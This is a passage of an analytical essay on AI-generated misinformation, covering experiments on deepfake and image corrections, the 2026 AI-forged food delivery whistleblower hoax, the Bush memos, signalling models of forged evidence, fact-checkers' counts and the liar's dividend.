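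So neither invented characters nor warnings that come too early can fully explain the leftover influence. But this study is about feelings towards politicians, which fact-checks of ordinary political claims hardly change either. It doesn't show that people still believed Pelosi had said those words.

The main evidence on the other side is *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), an experiment with 2,085 people. It used fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal involving sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos worsened people's attitudes towards the politician and made them less willing to vote for him or her. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

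A journalist's article may work better than a one-line label because it has room to give reasons and say what is known about the accused person. Clearing someone of a specific scandal may also be easier than removing the impression left by an extreme speech. Both explanations are guesses until someone compares labels and articles on the same video.

Corrections can also work well when the people are invented. In *Fact‐checking election‐campaign misinformation*, 406 participants followed a simulated campaign in an unfamiliar country and voted for fictional candidates. Fact-checks of the candidates' misleading statements greatly reduced both belief in the statements and votes for the candidates. In Carter's case, by contrast, the fake video was nearly everything participants knew about him.

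### Whether video is the problem

Neither study of deepfake warnings included a written version of the same confession or accusation, so they can't show whether the influence that remained after the warning came from seeing and hearing the person, or whether a written report with the same warning would have left just as much. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of deepfakes and found only six that compared them with other forms of misinformation, with mixed results.

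Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people believed a deepfake about as often as the same falsehood in text or audio. In Dan's experiment, fake videos damaged the politician but text-only fakes did not. These results are compatible if a video affects how people feel about someone more than whether they believe the claim, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

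Dan also found that videos made with ordinary editing did as much harm as deepfakes. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, researchers asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with tools available online, and the videos gave some viewers false memories. If crude fakes work, cheaper AI tools may increase the number of damaging videos more than the damage each one does.

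### A decisive experiment

In a better experiment, participants would believe the accused person is real. To avoid spreading lies about an actual official, researchers could use an actor and reveal the deception at the end. Some participants would watch the accusation on video, some would read it as text, and a control group would learn about the person without seeing the accusation. Each person in the first two groups would receive either no correction, a label before the accusation, the same label after it, or a fact-check that also states whether the accusation is true. Spearing and colleagues suggest testing warnings that explain how the fake was detected or why it was made.

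With about 250 people in each group, as in the hit-and-run experiments, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups. The groups in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment were less than a fifth of that size. Some groups should also see genuine recordings, with and without a false warning, to measure how much the warning leads people to disregard true information.

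The researchers should contact everyone again some weeks later, because no study in Ching and colleagues' review measured effects after a delay. The damage might fade, as it did for Pelosi and Buma, or it might grow if people remember the confession but forget the label, which psychologists call the *sleeper effect*.

Finally, participants should give their answers as probabilities. The researchers could ask how likely the video is to be fake, and how likely the person is to be guilty if it is fake and if it is genuine. They could use these three numbers to calculate how strongly each participant ought to believe the person is guilty, and compare this with the participant's actual belief. The viewer who gave 60%, 40% and 95% should arrive at 62%. If she said 85%, the video would be influencing her more than her own beliefs about it justify.

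## AI-made photographs attached to false headlines

*People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025) reports an experiment in which people believed a false headline more when its AI-made picture looked real and seemed to prove the story. Once participants learned that the headline was false, the quality of the picture no longer seemed to matter. Corrections seem to have worked better here than for John Carter's deepfaked bar confession, where viewers who knew it was fake still thought him guiltier than people who had never heard him confess.

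The 212 participants, all living in the United States, judged 40 headlines, each with a picture. Twenty headlines were true and had real photographs. For the other 20, Guo and colleagues took photorealistic images that people had made with the image generator Midjourney and shared on Reddit, and wrote a false headline to fit each one. The stories were about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. The researchers avoided politics and health to reduce the effect of existing opinions.

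Participants first saw each picture alone and rated, from 0 to 10, how surprising and how realistic it was. The headline then appeared, and they rated how much evidence the picture gave for it. In a second round, they saw all 40 pairs again and rated each headline from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Next, they saw the headlines without pictures, each labeled "this headline is TRUE" or "this headline is FALSE". They then rated their belief in each headline again, still without pictures. A week later, they tried to remember which label each headline had carried.

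### How much of a good picture's advantage survives

Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism in the picture, and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence strength. How surprising the picture was made no difference. The corrections cut average belief in the false headlines from 4.14 to 2.13. After the corrections, realism and evidence strength no longer predicted belief, nor did they predict how well people remembered the label a week later. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest checking the most persuasive images first.

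Some of the picture's influence probably survived the correction, but the analysis left this out by comparing headlines that participants had believed equally at the start. If one false headline's picture scored five points higher than another's on both scales, participants would start out believing that headline about 3.3 points more. Each extra point of initial belief went with 0.17 points more belief after the correction, so a gap of about 0.6 points should remain. By this estimate, the correction removes about five-sixths of the higher-scoring picture's advantage. The estimate is rough because it assumes that belief due to a picture lasts as well as belief due to anything else.

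Participants remembered the labels well. The published model implies an average score of about 7.5 after a week, on a scale where 5 meant no recollection and 10 meant certainty about the correct label. But this score doesn't measure lasting belief. Many readers of the warehouse fire story could recall the correction and still blamed the gas cylinders.

### Why the deepfake warnings seemed to do worse

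Part of the apparent conflict comes from how the researchers measured success. The specific warning about Carter's confession lowered guilt ratings by 1.52 points on a scale from −3 to +3, a quarter of the scale's length. The headline labels lowered belief by a fifth of their scale. The warning looks weaker because Clark and Lewandowsky also questioned people who had not heard the confession, and those people gave lower ratings than the warned viewers. Guo and colleagues showed every group both the headline and the picture, so the average of 2.13 might be higher or lower than what people would have answered without one or the other.

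The corrections were also worded differently. "This headline is FALSE" rebuts the claim itself, so a reader who fully trusts the correction has no reason to believe the headline, however convincing the picture. The deepfake label only undercut the video as evidence, but that alone doesn't explain why warned viewers thought Carter guiltier than control viewers did.

Spearing and colleagues came closer to a rebutting correction in their hit-and-run experiments. They warned viewers that the video's content was "likely to be false", and some suspicion of the politician remained. However, "likely" is much weaker than "FALSE", and a viewer who saw even a small chance that the witness was real had reason to stay a little suspicious.

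The effect of the headline labels is puzzling because they did not mention the photographs. In the bribery example, an auditor's denial left belief at 38% when bank records were expensive to forge and at only 1.5% when they were free. By the same reasoning, people who thought a photograph was strong evidence should have resisted the label more than people who thought it was weak. They resisted it barely more, which suggests that they treated the label as conclusive. That is sensible when the label comes from the experimenters and nobody disputes it. Readers who only half trust a fact-checker would have more reason to keep believing a headline with a convincing photograph.

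Another possible explanation is that participants could not see the pictures when they rated their belief again. They had read 40 labels since they last saw a picture, so many of them may have struggled to remember a particular image. The deepfake viewers also answered after their video had ended, but they had just watched a single clip. Researchers could test this explanation by showing the pictures again beside half of the headlines in the last round.

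The absence of politics explains little, because the deepfake about the vegan influencer's burger was not political either, and most of its viewers believed the story despite the warning. It may matter more that viewers of the deepfakes had to judge whether an accused person was guilty, while viewers of an invented landslide had nobody to suspect.

The instructions may be the most important difference. Guo and colleagues told participants to rate the headlines using the information they had just received, so a low rating could mean that someone remembered the label and did as asked. Clark and Lewandowsky asked viewers what they thought about Carter, and acknowledge that how they framed the task may have contributed to their result. But initial belief predicted the final ratings, which should not have happened if the instructions were the only influence. Some participants may have forgotten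 a label and relied on their first impression.

Together, the missing control group, the firmer wording and the instructions could explain most of the conflict without any special difference between photographs and video. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, the study of an undergraduate's homemade deepfakes, adds some support. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers found that the debriefing had worked and that the fakes had caused no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. A debriefing normally tells people both that the story is untrue and that the evidence is fake, and it comes from the people who made the fake, which seldom happens with real forgeries.

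### What the ratings leave uncertain

Guo and colleagues did not randomly assign better or worse pictures to the same headline, so they can't show that realism caused belief. Participants rated the strength of the evidence with the headline in view, and those who already found a story plausible may have rated its picture as stronger evidence. The realism ratings came before the headline, so they are less prone to this bias, but a trusting person might still rate both pictures and headlines highly.

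The analysis also added the effects of realism and evidence strength, but for a careful reader they should multiply. A realistic photograph of an empty beach is no reason to believe that a shark attacked someone there, and neither is an obviously fake photograph of the attack. Psychologists have found that even pictures that provide no evidence for a statement can make it more credible, perhaps because they make it easier to imagine. So some of the link between realism and belief may have little to do with weighing evidence.

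Looking closely at the pictures may have helped people a little. Another 150 participants judged the same headlines without rating the pictures first. Their average belief in the false headlines was 4.41, compared with 4.14 in the main experiment, while their belief in the true ones was almost the same (4.78, compared with 4.81). The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the difference for false headlines was barely significant (p = 0.041). More strikingly, the second group believed true headlines only 0.37 points more than false ones on a ten-point scale.

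Every label was correct, and nobody contradicted them. No false headline reappeared with a second photograph from another angle, though a forger could now produce one in seconds.

### Whether video persuades better than text

All of this assumes that visual evidence makes a false claim more persuasive. Guo and colleagues could not test this because every headline had a picture, but Barari and colleagues presented the same falsehood in different formats. In autumn 2020, they surveyed 5,724 Americans, who scrolled through a news feed. For some, the feed included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run in that year's Democratic presidential primary. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read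 it as text. The video did not make people dislike Warren significantly more than the audio, the text or an ordinary attack advertisement did.

Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, also found that people rated fake political videos no more credible than the same falsehood in text. In a test on 443 people in Ireland, some of the homemade deepfakes reduced reported intentions to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but the deepfakes did not consistently work better than plain text. Of the six format comparisons in Ching and colleagues' review, two found that deepfakes created false memories no more often than text, two found deepfakes no more credible than text, and two found them more credible and more vivid.

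*Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* (Lee and Hameleers, 2025) reports the clearest advantage for video over text in a non-political setting. About two-thirds of the 308 participants, all American Facebook users, saw a false claim that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer, attributed to a fictional World Health Organization doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with this and two related statements averaged 3.10 among people who watched a deepfake of the doctor, 2.63 among people who read the claim and 2.41 among people who saw an unrelated post about meteors. The difference between video and text was only just significant (p = 0.048). People who said they cared most about reaching accurate conclusions on health were more affected by the video than others were.

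The doctor's video was at most evidence that a doctor had made the claim about cold water, not that the claim was true, and the written version also attributed the claim to a doctor. The face and voice may have made her seem more real or more expert. A fake video is closer to proof when the words themselves are the offence, as in a confession or a bigoted remark. This could help explain why Dan found that fake scandal videos damaged a politician while text-only fakes did not, although the Warren result doesn't fit this pattern.

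*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) compared several kinds of fake video. Its 802 Austrian participants saw a post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine interview clip about Christian values. The others saw a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine, with one of three videos below it: the same clip, a "cheapfake" made with ordinary editing, or a deepfake. Both ratings in the table use a scale from 1 to 7.

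| What participants saw | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her perceived integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake, false caption | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 4.01 | 3.54 |

Participants found the deepfake about one point less credible than the genuine clip, yet it still increased belief in the false claim and lowered her perceived integrity. Similarly, some viewers of the deepfake confessions relied on a video they thought was fake. But these are averages, so the participants who doubted the deepfake may not be the ones who believed its claim. The researchers found no sign that the loss of credibility explained the change in belief, which is weak evidence that the two can occur separately.

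The experiment had no text-only version. The closest was a genuine clip under a false caption, which raised belief by 0.40 points, compared with 0.54 for the deepfake, so the fake speech may have added very little to the written claim. However, neither the caption's effect nor its difference from either fake was statistically detectable. The cheapfake is also a poor test of gullibility because its editor spliced in von der Leyen's real words from another interview, in which she said that Christian refugees were welcome, so viewers had some genuine evidence for their conclusion.

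If a written lie deceives about as many people as a fake video, cheap video forgery adds less to the problem than its realism suggests, because false stories have always cost almost nothing to write. That conclusion fits the videos in these experiments better than current ones. Lee and Hameleers collected their data in 2021 and Weikmann and colleagues in 2023, using face-swapping apps, and visible or audible flaws can make a video less believable than text. If the link between realism and belief in the photograph experiment is causal, better forgeries would give video more of an advantage over text.

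The content of a fake may matter as much as its quality. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Of those who saw a fake clip of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, 89% recognised it as fake. Only 21% of those who saw a fake clip of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan recognised it. A forger may therefore deceive more people with dull material, such as a bank record or an internal memo, but none of these experiments tested a forged document.

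## The food delivery hoax of January 2026

In the first days of 2026, an anonymous hoaxer sent a forged company report to Casey Newton, an American journalist who covers technology companies in the newsletter Platformer. The report fooled him at first, and he described how in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

The hoax began with a Reddit post from a new account called Trowaway_whistleblow. The writer claimed to be a software engineer about to leave an unnamed food delivery company. According to the post, the company slowed down standard deliveries so that priority orders would look faster, and charged customers a fee that it spent on lobbying against drivers' unions. The post also claimed that the company gave each driver a secret "desperation score". Drivers who instantly accepted badly paid orders supposedly got a high score, and the app then stopped showing them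 the well-paid ones.

About 86,000 people upvoted the post, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views. Jones (2026) notes in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets treated the allegations as credible. Many readers already suspected delivery apps of cheating drivers, and they had some reason to. Uber, for example, once used a secret tool called Greyball to hide from regulators.

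Newton messaged the writer, who replied nine minutes later on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the writer sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name hidden. The next morning an 18-page report arrived, titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It was dated October 2024, was marked "Confidential" on every page, and appeared to come from a behavioural economics group at Uber.

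Most of the report described the system behind the desperation score, with charts, diagrams and formulas. It also backed up every other accusation in the post, including those unrelated to the score. Towards the end it became more outrageous, with plans to find distressed drivers through their Apple Watches and to listen for crying through their phones.

Newton thought the report looked like many AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. He also admits to wishful thinking, since this was the sort of story he hoped to publish. He writes that for most of his career such a document would have seemed highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make. Hardly anyone would have written 18 technical pages just to trick a reporter. By 2026, an AI tool could produce the report in minutes and the badge in seconds.

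### What gave it away

The writer said that other reporters had the document too, and asked when Newton would publish. Newton asked whether the writer had a colleague who could help explain it, and the writer replied, "Not really". Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect the invisible watermark that Google's image tools leave in their output. According to the result, Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the writer said goodbye and later deleted the Signal account.

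Newton also showed the report to a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who found mistakes in it. The engineer explained that companies write narrow reports on the results of experiments and do not put sinister plans for exploiting people and evading regulators in writing. Other people noticed that the original post was in much better English than the writer's replies to comments. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* adds that the news site The Verge had also received an employee card, and that AI detectors and chatbots flagged both the card and the post as probably AI-made.

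The watermark was the most direct clue, but Newton found it only because the hoaxer had used a Google tool and left the mark intact. It was a clue about the badge, and it discredited the report only indirectly, because someone who fakes a badge is probably not an employee with access to internal papers. The engineer's objections would have held whichever tool the hoaxer used, but a reporter needs to know such an engineer. The refusal to give a name was weak evidence by itself, because genuine whistleblowers are often afraid to give theirs. If half of them would refuse and nearly all hoaxers would, a refusal only about doubles the odds of a hoax.

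Newton's article was an undercutting correction, so readers who accept it should return to what they believed about delivery apps before the post appeared, which for some was already a strong suspicion. The companies issued rebutting corrections. According to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax*, DoorDash's chief executive wrote that the post was not about DoorDash and that he would fire anyone who promoted such a culture. An Uber executive wrote that it was definitely not about Uber Eats and was probably invented. Both men had an interest in denying the accusations, so a careful reader would give their word less weight than an outsider's.

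DoorDash responded to the post before anyone had exposed it as a hoax, and the company's head of corporate affairs said DoorDash would have done the same if it had known the post was AI-made. She compared the post to a house fire, which people should put out before arguing about whether an arsonist started it. That approach makes sense for a company that knows the accusation is false, but a reporter first has to find out whether it is.

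### The Bush memos of 2004

Newton compares his experience with an earlier scandal. On 8 September 2004, two months before the American presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* broadcast a story about President George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s. The story relied on four memos, supposedly written by Bush's late commander, Jerry Killian, which suggested that Bush had disobeyed an order to take a medical examination and that friends of his family had tried to make his record look better.

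CBS News' *CBS Ousts 4 For Bush Guard Story* recounts that critics questioned the memos almost immediately. CBS defended them for 12 days before conceding that it could not authenticate them. An independent panel later found ten serious defects in the reporting. The programme had obtained some of the memos only three days before the broadcast, and its producer relied heavily on a telephone call in which she read them to Killian's former superior. She told the panel that he had confirmed their content, but he denied having done so, and when he later saw the memos he thought they were bogus. CBS dismissed the producer and asked three executives to resign.

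The panel did not go as far as calling the memos forgeries, but its typewriter expert, Peter Tytell, was more certain. *Panel Observations Peter Tytell's Analysis of Typestyle Issues*, an appendix to the panel's report, explains that wide letters in the memos took up more space than narrow ones, a feature most typewriters of the period lacked. The letters closely matched Times New Roman, a typeface then found only on machines for printing books and newspapers. One memo also had a small raised "th" after a number.

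The IBM Selectric Composer was the closest match among office machines, but it was expensive, hard to use and intended mainly for printers. Someone would have had to weld on two extra keys, and several letters would still have been slightly the wrong shape. Tytell concluded that the memos came from a computer. He admitted that the comparison was partly subjective because CBS had only degraded copies. The panel found him persuasive but could not be sure that he had considered every typewriter of the time.

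If Tytell was right, the memos took little effort to make, since anyone can type a page in Times New Roman. A convincing forgery would have required an old typewriter, and the forger either did not know that or did not bother to use one. Before generative AI, low-effort forgeries usually contained mistakes of this kind. The mistakes in the Uber report were in its content, where only someone who knew the industry could see them, and newer AI models probably make fewer such mistakes.

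The better forgery nevertheless did less damage, because Newton kept checking and CBS did not. The panel found that people at CBS cared less about authenticating the memos because they felt the content was true. Newton had the same feeling, and the same fear that a competitor would publish first, but he asked for a second source, so nobody had to resign.

### Why evidence has to cost liars more

Newton's reasoning about the time a document takes to make is an informal version of signalling theory, a branch of economics. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked why employers might value a degree even if students learn nothing useful. Employers can't see directly who is able. But if studying is easier for able people, a degree may be worth the effort for them and not for anyone else, in which case only able people will get one. Applied to evidence, a document separates honest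 senders from dishonest ones when

cost to an honest sender < benefit of being believed < cost to a dishonest sender

Evidence has to be harder for dishonest people to provide than for honest ones. If a document is equally hard for both to provide, either both will send it or neither will. A hoaxer has to write a report, while a real insider only has to copy one that already exists, although doing so may put their job at risk.

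Suppose 1,000 anonymous people send a reporter shocking stories about their employers. 200 are telling the truth and 800 are making it up, so a story starts with a 20% chance of being true. Half of the honest people dare to attach an internal document, for a total of 100 genuine documents. The hoaxers attach a forgery if they are willing to spend the time to make one. The percentages of willing hoaxers in this table are invented, but it seems safe to assume that few would spend a working week on a forgery.

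| Time needed to forge a document | Hoaxers willing to do it | Forged documents | Chance that a story with a document is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1% | 8 | 93% |
| 5 hours | 10% | 80 | 56% |
| 10 minutes | 40% | 320 | 24% |
| None | 100% | 800 | 11% |

In the last row, a story is less believable with a document than without one, because every hoaxer can attach a forgery while half of the real insiders are still too frightened to send documents. A reporter who noticed this would start to prefer stories without documents, and hoaxers would respond by attaching them less often, until hoaxers and insiders attached them equally often. A story would then have a 20% chance of being true with or without a document, so the reporter would learn nothing from whether it had one.

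In this example a story is either true or false, but people also exaggerate. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) deals with lies of different sizes. Suppose a source knows how badly a company treats its drivers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants readers to think the treatment is somewhat worse than it is. The further the claim is from the truth, the worse the consequences for the source, which might be a guilty conscience, a legal penalty or the work of falsifying records.

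Kartik shows that nearly everyone exaggerates in this situation, but that readers can often correct for it. Below a certain point on the scale, each true value leads to a different claim, so a reader who understands the source's motives can work out the true value from the claim. But the scale has a top, and sources with worse things to report make claims that cluster near it, so readers can't tell those cases apart.

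As lying gets cheaper, the crowd grows. In a simple version of the model, the source loses the square of the distance between what readers believe and what the source wants them to believe, plus the cost of lying times the square of the lie. The part of the scale on which readers can work out the truth is then at most

1 − r(1 − e^(−1/r))

where r is how far above the truth the source wants readers' belief to be, divided by the cost of lying. When r is 0.1, readers can work out the truth on up to 90% of the scale. If lying becomes ten times cheaper, r rises to 1 and the figure falls to 37%. If it becomes ten times cheaper again, the figure is 5%. The most extreme claims become uninformative first, which is a good reason to be wary of a leaked report in which the company's behaviour gets worse on every page.

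When evidence is free to fabricate, a source's claim is what economists call cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides want similar things, but that readers learn nothing if their interests are too far from the source's. A friend's restaurant recommendation, for example, is useful because the friend has little reason to lie. So when forgery is free, a document is about as trustworthy as the person who sent it.

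These models assume that readers know how much work a forgery takes. Newton writes about AI for a living, but for a while he judged the report as if forging it still took a lot of work. Hoaxers gain most before readers learn to give documents less weight.

A reporter can also ask for something that is still hard to fake, as Newton did when he asked for a name and a professional profile. A convincing identity needs colleagues and a history that other people can check. Unfortunately, an honest insider who would have sent an anonymous document in 2015, and been believed, may now have to reveal who they are or stay silent.

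### Do cheap fakes destroy the value of recordings?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about audio and video recordings. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini argues that recordings support our trust in what people tell us. They can settle disputes, as when a video contradicts an official's account. They also discourage lying in the first place, because anyone who describes a public event knows that a recording might turn up. If recordings become easy to fake, liars have less to fear from them, and testimony may become less reliable even about events that nobody has faked. This would add to the harm that Don Fallis describes, in which genuine recordings also become less informative.

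Joshua Habgood-Coote disagrees in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023). People have manipulated photographs since the nineteenth century, he points out, without making photographs useless. He argues that trust in recordings has always depended on social norms about how people make, edit and share them, as well as on the difficulty of faking them. Readers can rely on a newspaper photograph partly because a photographer who alters one may lose their job. Keith Raymond Harris's *Video on Demand* (2021) argues that viewers judge a video by its source as well as its content, so a realistic video from a dubious source may convince nobody.

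One reply to Habgood-Coote is that some of the most valuable recordings come from strangers. When a passer-by films a police officer beating someone, no employer vouches for the film, and people used to believe it mostly because a stranger could not have faked it. Habgood-Coote could answer that journalists can find the passer-by, look for other witnesses and compare the film with the place. Newton checked his document in this way, and two of the three things that exposed the hoax, the engineer and the request for a name, had little to do with technology. The comparison with CBS also favours Habgood-Coote, because CBS fell for a crude forgery after ignoring ordinary rules of journalism, and following those rules protected Newton from a much better one.

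But following those rules takes time, and journalists developed them when few people sent forged documents. A newsroom that can investigate five suspicious leaks a week may not be able to investigate fifty. So Rini and Fallis seem right that it matters how easy forgery is, even if social practices determine whether people can still rely on recordings. How much it matters depends on how many forgeries there are.

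### How common fabricated evidence is

*Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives an informal count of the fact checks in which the charity suspected AI was involved. There were four in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

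These numbers do not form a clear trend. Full Fact published over 750 fact checks and related items in 2025, or about 63 a month, so 27 would have been more than 40% of an average month's output. October 2025 may have been unusually busy, or the charity may have counted differently in 2026. Fact-checkers may also choose to check AI fakes because such fakes are striking or easy to disprove. The charity warns that its counts do not measure how common AI-made content is.

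In its annual report, Full Fact (2026) finds that people mislead with genuine information more often than they fabricate it. For example, they quote real statistics without a starting point or a time period, or present a correlation as a cause. In April 2026 the charity looked at local election leaflets from across England and found more than 50 with a chart or graphic. At least 14 of these were unsourced or misleading, or lacked reliable evidence for a specific claim about how local people would vote. Some used national polls to make claims about one area, and several had bars that did not match the numbers, neither of which requires AI.

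Free forgery changes little about how fact-checkers correct such a leaflet, because they can point to the right figures and readers can often follow the explanation themselves. The trials in which fact-checks reduced belief in political claims are therefore still a reasonable guide to much of what fact-checkers do. They are a poorer guide to cases like the article that Full Fact checked in 2025, which imitated the Guardian's design and carried the name of Yvette Cooper, then home secretary. Checking such a false attribution can require confirmation from the person or institution named, which may take time.

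Many AI fakes also seem to do little harm. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in Britain saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 gave a substantially false or misleading impression and that the other 18 were wrong only in a narrow sense. But they found that only 46 of the 112 had substantial potential to cause specific harm, such as scams, bad health advice or social unrest, while the rest had little or none.

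The 46 items were classed as potentially harmful based on a model of how misinformation causes harm, not on a count of people who were hurt. The sample was also a snapshot, and it included false statements by chatbots, which are wrong answers rather than forged evidence. These limits mean the 41% figure can't be applied to all AI fakes. Still, the study suggests that counting AI-made items overstates the problem, since more than half of even these widely seen examples could do little damage.

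Counts like these also leave out forgeries that never become public. If Newton had ignored the 18-page report sent to him and other reporters, no fact-checker would have recorded it.

### The burden on checkers

A forgery can do harm even if nobody publishes it. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter about digital deception, told Platformer that people can now "bog down reporters" with fake evidence convincing enough to need checking, on a scale that was impossible before. He assumed this hoax was a prank, but noted that Russian influence operations deliberately waste journalists' time with false leads.

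In the example of the 1,000 anonymous stories, suppose a reporter needs four hours to check each document and always reaches the right answer. When a forgery takes 40 hours to make, nearly every document is real, and the reporter spends about 4.3 hours for each true story. When a forgery takes ten minutes, that rises to about 17 hours, so the reporter produces about a quarter as many stories in a working week, even with the same perfect judgement.

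Checking may also be getting harder for other reasons. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-drafted summary of interviews by the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that investigators used to need little more than a laptop and a phone but may now need costly software. They also have less material to compare a suspicious image with. One satellite company stopped releasing daily pictures of the Middle East in April 2026, and far less footage comes out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine.

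The verification expert Henk van Ess described the further difficulty of pictures that are real except for one altered detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. He thinks reporters who rely only on a detector or only on traditional detective work will probably fail. Doing both takes longer, and a newsroom without the time may ignore anonymous documents altogether and miss the real ones.

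## Genuine evidence called fake, and corrections that are themselves fabricated

If newsrooms stop reading anonymous documents, the people whom genuine documents would have exposed are safer without doing anything. If the evidence comes out anyway, they can still say it is fake. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of that claim the *liar's dividend* in their law review article *Deep Fakes* (2019).

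Chesney and Citron describe two ways a liar can deny what a genuine recording shows. One is to produce a fake that seems to contradict it, which is risky because somebody may expose the fake. The other is to call the recording a deepfake, which requires only an audience that knows recordings can be faked. Chesney and Citron therefore expected the "liar's dividend", the benefit liars get from calling real evidence fake, to grow as the public learned about deepfakes. They also thought that distrust of the news would help liars, and that a liar's supporters would welcome an excuse not to believe what they saw.

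### Why denial pays more when forgery is cheap

Suppose the politician in the bribery example is guilty and the bank record is genuine. If he confesses, everyone will believe he took the bribe, but if he calls the record a forgery, readers have to weigh it against his word. His denial is weak evidence of innocence because almost anyone in his position would deny the bribe, say all of the innocent and 90% of the guilty.

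| What readers know | Belief if forgery is costly | Belief if forgery is free |
|---|---|---|
| The record has turned up | 85% | 12% |
| He calls the record a forgery | 83% | 11% |
| He confesses | 100% | 100% |

When a guilty politician calls a genuine record fake instead of confessing, belief in his guilt is 17 points lower if forgery is expensive and 89 points lower if it is free. The denial itself accounts for only a point or two of either gap. The rest comes from how easily the record could exist if he were innocent. A careful reader who already knows what forgery costs therefore learns almost nothing from "it's a fake". But if a reader has never thought about the cost of forgery, their belief in his guilt may fall most of the way from 85% to 12% when the politician raises the possibility.

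Whether public education makes this worse depends on what people learn. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, a general warning made viewers doubt a genuine confession. Training people to tell fakes from genuine material may avoid this. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that short lessons made people up to 13 percentage points better at telling fake images from real ones, without reducing their trust in the real ones.

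Correcting people's judgements about video may be harder. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged whether videos were fake, learned the right answer for each one, and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose only from 63% to 68% for one set of videos and from 60% to 68% for another, and nearly a fifth of the judgements that had been right became wrong. People caught more of the fakes the second time but rejected genuine videos about as often as before.

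### Politicians who cry fake

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. The remarks were embarrassing or insensitive, mostly about race, ethnicity or gender. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a report based on its transcript.

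The researchers then showed some participants an invented reply from the politician. In one version, the politician stressed that it is hard to know what is true when so much information is false or misleading. This resembled a remark by Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, who dismissed a human rights report by saying that "you can forge anything these days". In the other version, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to stay loyal. A comparison group saw no reply. All participants then said whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them, and donate money.

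The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each reply raised support compared with no reply in the two experiments that used both text and video.

| Experiment | How people learned of the remark | "Anything could be false" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | None detectable | None detectable |
| November 2022 | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
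| November 2022 | Video | None detectable | 0.14 |

Across the four experiments that compared the replies with silence, the average gains for text were 0.17 and 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the report without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a reply. Even people from the other party became somewhat more favourable.

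The gain in support did not clearly depend on people disbelieving the story. The first four experiments found no consistent drop in belief. In the fifth, participants answered a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44% agreed when there was no reply, compared with about 35% when there was one. Most of the people who stopped agreeing moved to the middle of the scale rather than rejecting the story. That doubt may be enough for politicians, since many voters will not punish someone for a remark he or she may never have made. The denials had no detectable effect on trust in the media compared with silence.

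Mentioning misinformation may not make a false denial more effective. In the third experiment, 2,996 people read a denial that mentioned misinformation, a plain denial or an apology. Compared with the apology, the denial that mentioned misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support and the plain denial 0.05 more. The difference between the two denials was not statistically significant (p = 0.167). Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that liars might have done about as well in the past, although plain denials may also work better now than they used to.

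### Why video resisted, and whether it still does

The gap between text and video may reflect how hard people thought each was to fake. Anyone can make up a written story, so a reader of the report had only the writer's word against the politician's. In 2021, most viewers probably thought a video was hard to fake. If that explains the gap, it should close as people learn how easy faking video has become.

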